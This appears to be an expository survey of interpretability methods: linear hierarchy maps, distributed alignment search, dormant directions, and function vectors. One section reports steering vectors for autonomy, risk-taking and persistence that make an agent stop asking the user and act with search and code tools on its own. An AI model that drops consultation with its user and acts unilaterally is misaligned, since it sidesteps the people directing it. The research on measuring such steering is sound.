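Families and members form a small hierarchy, and language models represent many larger ones. For example, Osaka is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These hierarchies consist of facts rather than actions, but the model's next word still depends on them.

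For each level, they fitted a linear map from a child's state ("Osaka") to its parent's ("Japan"), using eight examples. They inverted the map to get one direction per parent. To read the parent from a new state, they picked the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with that state. To change the parent, they added the new parent's direction and subtracted the old one's, at the last token of the child's name in every layer. A change succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels.

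| Hierarchy | Parent read correctly | Parent changed |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

The researchers also varied how many dimensions the inverted map could use. Scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose states have 3,072 to 5,120. They averaged over hierarchies and chose one limit per model for all levels, so we can't infer from this figure how many dimensions a coarse or a fine distinction needs. A linear classifier needs at most $n-1$ directions to separate $n$ categories. The data for Llama 3.1 8B had 5 top-level regions and 168 countries, so 4 directions would be enough for the regions, but the countries could need up to 167. Most of the 150 to 250 dimensions might therefore serve the finer levels. Repeating the test separately for each level would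 show whether they do.

The parents' directions clustered by branch, with Asia in one group and Africa in another. Within a branch, the two main directions of variation mostly reflected the level. The invented example is laid out similarly, with a large difference between groups and smaller ones inside each. Sakata and colleagues also cite earlier work by Park and colleagues, which found roughly perpendicular subspaces for hierarchical concepts in the matrix that converts the final state into logits.

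Either the coarse or the fine reading could be wrong while the other was right. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method gave the right continent but the wrong country, India. For "dolphin", it gave the right order, Cetacea, but the wrong class, fish.

When the researchers applied a map from one hierarchy to another, they could often still read the parent correctly, but they were much worse at changing it, and for some pairs of hierarchies they almost never succeeded. Likewise, a fine direction from one family of tools might still be readable in another family but not work for steering there.

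### Five trait vectors and one tendency to act

Separately trained directions can also affect the same coarse choice. Yap wrote pairs of prompts to bring out or suppress five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. For each trait, Yap fitted a linear probe to SAE features and converted the probe's weights $w$ into a steering vector, $v = W_{\text{dec}}^\top w$.

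The model then did 50 tasks in each of 36 conditions. It could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, it mostly asked the user questions. The table shows how the three vectors that Yap counts as successful changed the mix of tool calls, each at the setting chosen for this comparison.

| Vector | Total calls | Ask the user | Search | Run code | Files |
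|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Autonomy | 111 | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% |
| Tool use | 213 | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% |
| Deference | 87 | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% |

All three moved the coarse choice from asking to acting, but differed in which tools the model then used. Yap concludes that the five traits share one "agency axis" and that the kind of action is a secondary effect.

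Two of the five vectors barely support this conclusion. Yap scored a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a run in which the model made no calls also counted. The next table compares all vectors at the same strength using Cohen's $d$, the difference from the unsteered model divided by the typical spread between runs.

| Vector | Never asks the user | Number of other calls |
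|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 |

The vectors for persistence and risk had the largest effect on "autonomy", but they mainly stopped the model from asking and did not clearly increase the number of other calls. Surprisingly, adding the deference vector also made the model ask less, perhaps because Yap's prompts defined deference partly as following instructions literally. Adding a large vector in almost any direction might also have reduced asking, since asking was so dominant here. Random vectors of the same length would test that, but Yap does not report any.

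The shared tendency does not correspond to a single direction in the hidden state. No two of the five vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.09. Most of them come from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret, but even the two from the same layer (tool use and risk) were nearly perpendicular. Later layers may turn the different changes these vectors make into one common state. A researcher could test this by comparing how each vector changes the state a few layers later.

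Adding the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt had a moderate effect on the number of other calls ($d = 0.61$), but adding it only during text generation had no clear effect. Yap infers that the model commits to asking or acting while it reads. However, the first generated token depends on the state at the end of the prompt, so steering only during generation could not change how a response began.

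### Directions that the network does not normally use

A swap along a learned direction can change the answer even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with two perpendicular directions. The first differs between the two inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs, so it is dormant. A learned direction can combine them:

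$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{ignored}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

Suppose the source state is (2, 0) and the base state is (0, 0), where the first number is the ignored one and the second is the dormant one. Copying the whole state has no effect on the output, because only the ignored number changes. Swapping along $v$ instead gives (1, 1). The dormant number is now 1, a value that neither input produced, so the swap changes the output through a signal the network was not using.

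Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the task where GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Using DAS, they found a direction inside a feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although that layer contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that carried the same information and passed further tests. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, because a feed-forward layer has many internal directions that don't affect its output.

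The same algebra is also consistent with a network that uses two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general account. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024. A direction that really carries a choice may also have an ignored part, so finding such a part does not rule a direction out.

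*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a test that does not depend on either reading. It compares the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer the other way. In the example above, swapping along $v$ has an effect of 1, swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1, and swapping the whole state has no effect.

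In six language models with up to 1 billion parameters, copying a direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For one film review, copying the whole state of the verb at layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire input did, while copying a learned direction moved it 86% as far. Holding later attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the direction's extra effect, summed over all sites, so much of that extra effect came from changes in what later tokens attended to.

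The training objective explains most of the excess. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. At the last state before the output, directions trained this way had a median effect 1.6 to 3.0 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect differed from that target by a median of 3%. A larger effect than that of replacing the whole state is therefore not evidence that a learned direction isolates a choice especially well.

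This problem bears harder on fine claims. In the simplest case, the largest effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that affects the output. The ratio is 1.2 at 45° and 3.4 at 80°. Two requests for tools in the same family may differ a good deal in wording and only slightly in whatever determines the tool. That makes for a large angle and leaves much room for an inflated effect. Coarse claims are often easier to defend, because copying the whole state already switches the choice, as it did at layer 24 in the tool-call experiment.

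### Flexible maps and rival explanations

DAS searches only linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map without this restriction can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect match then gives no information about the network, and there is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

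One reply is to allow only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have clearly non-linear representations. This somewhat supports using linear maps, but researchers who search mostly with linear methods would be unlikely to find a counterexample.

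Linear maps can also overfit. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the accuracy of the swaps in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map itself has learned part of the task.

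The proof covers both coarse and fine claims, but in practice the risk is greater for fine claims because they need more directions and, as with probes, usually have fewer examples per option. To see how much of the match comes from the map, researchers could test the fitted map on tools and requests left out of training, and fit the same kind of map to a random network of the same size.

Even with a fixed kind of map, the best explanation may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that different circuits and different algorithms can account for the same behaviour, and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of the same network. This is a bigger problem for coarse claims, because a coarse choice leaves more of the mechanism unspecified. For example, one tool-calling program might first choose whether to make a call and then pick a tool. Another might score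 every tool and the text answer together, and make a call whenever a tool scores highest. Adding a vector that favours calls would produce a call in both, since in the second program it could lower the score of the text answer. Both would then name a suitable tool, as the steered model of Chen and colleagues mostly did.

A prompt that lists no tools can help distinguish the two programs, because the second would have no tool to score and should answer in text. But when Gong and colleagues left only the call format in the system prompt, Qwen3-8B nearly always opened a call. The first program explains this more easily, at least for that model, though the model could also have been scoring tools it made up.

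### Where a choice is found and where to change it

Finding where a network holds information doesn't necessarily show where to edit that information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compares causal tracing, a form of activation patching, with edits to a model's weights that replace one stored fact with another. The tracing results gave no useful guidance on which feed-forward layer to edit. Tracing results were related to success for one other kind of edit, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

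Makelov and colleagues suggest an explanation. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple change in the weights, so that weight change can also work by activating a dormant direction. It could then succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

The direct evidence here concerns fine choices, since the edits replace one particular answer with another. For coarse choices, successful steering at a layer is poor evidence that the model makes the choice there. Yap's successful vectors came from layers 15, 21 and 22, and all of them moved the model from asking to acting.

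*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether a few attention heads are enough to set the kind of task by examining function vectors. A function vector is the sum of selected heads' average outputs on prompts with worked examples. Adding it while the model processes a prompt without examples should make the model do the same task, such as naming a country's capital. The vector sets the task, which is a coarse choice, and the model still has to find the answer.

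One study tested function vectors on eleven tasks and a wide range of models. For only 20% of model-task pairs, the vectors with their original settings recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples gave. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. On the capitals task, Mistral-v0.3 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had an effect, and its accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of all its heads. So even a coarse choice can be spread over much of a layer or network.

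Translation into English worked best with relatively few heads, while translation out of English improved with 64 or 128. One possible reason is that a vector for translating out of English also has to specify French, Spanish, German or Italian, which is a finer choice. A researcher could test this by comparing how many heads it takes to start a translation with how many it takes to switch its target from French to Spanish.
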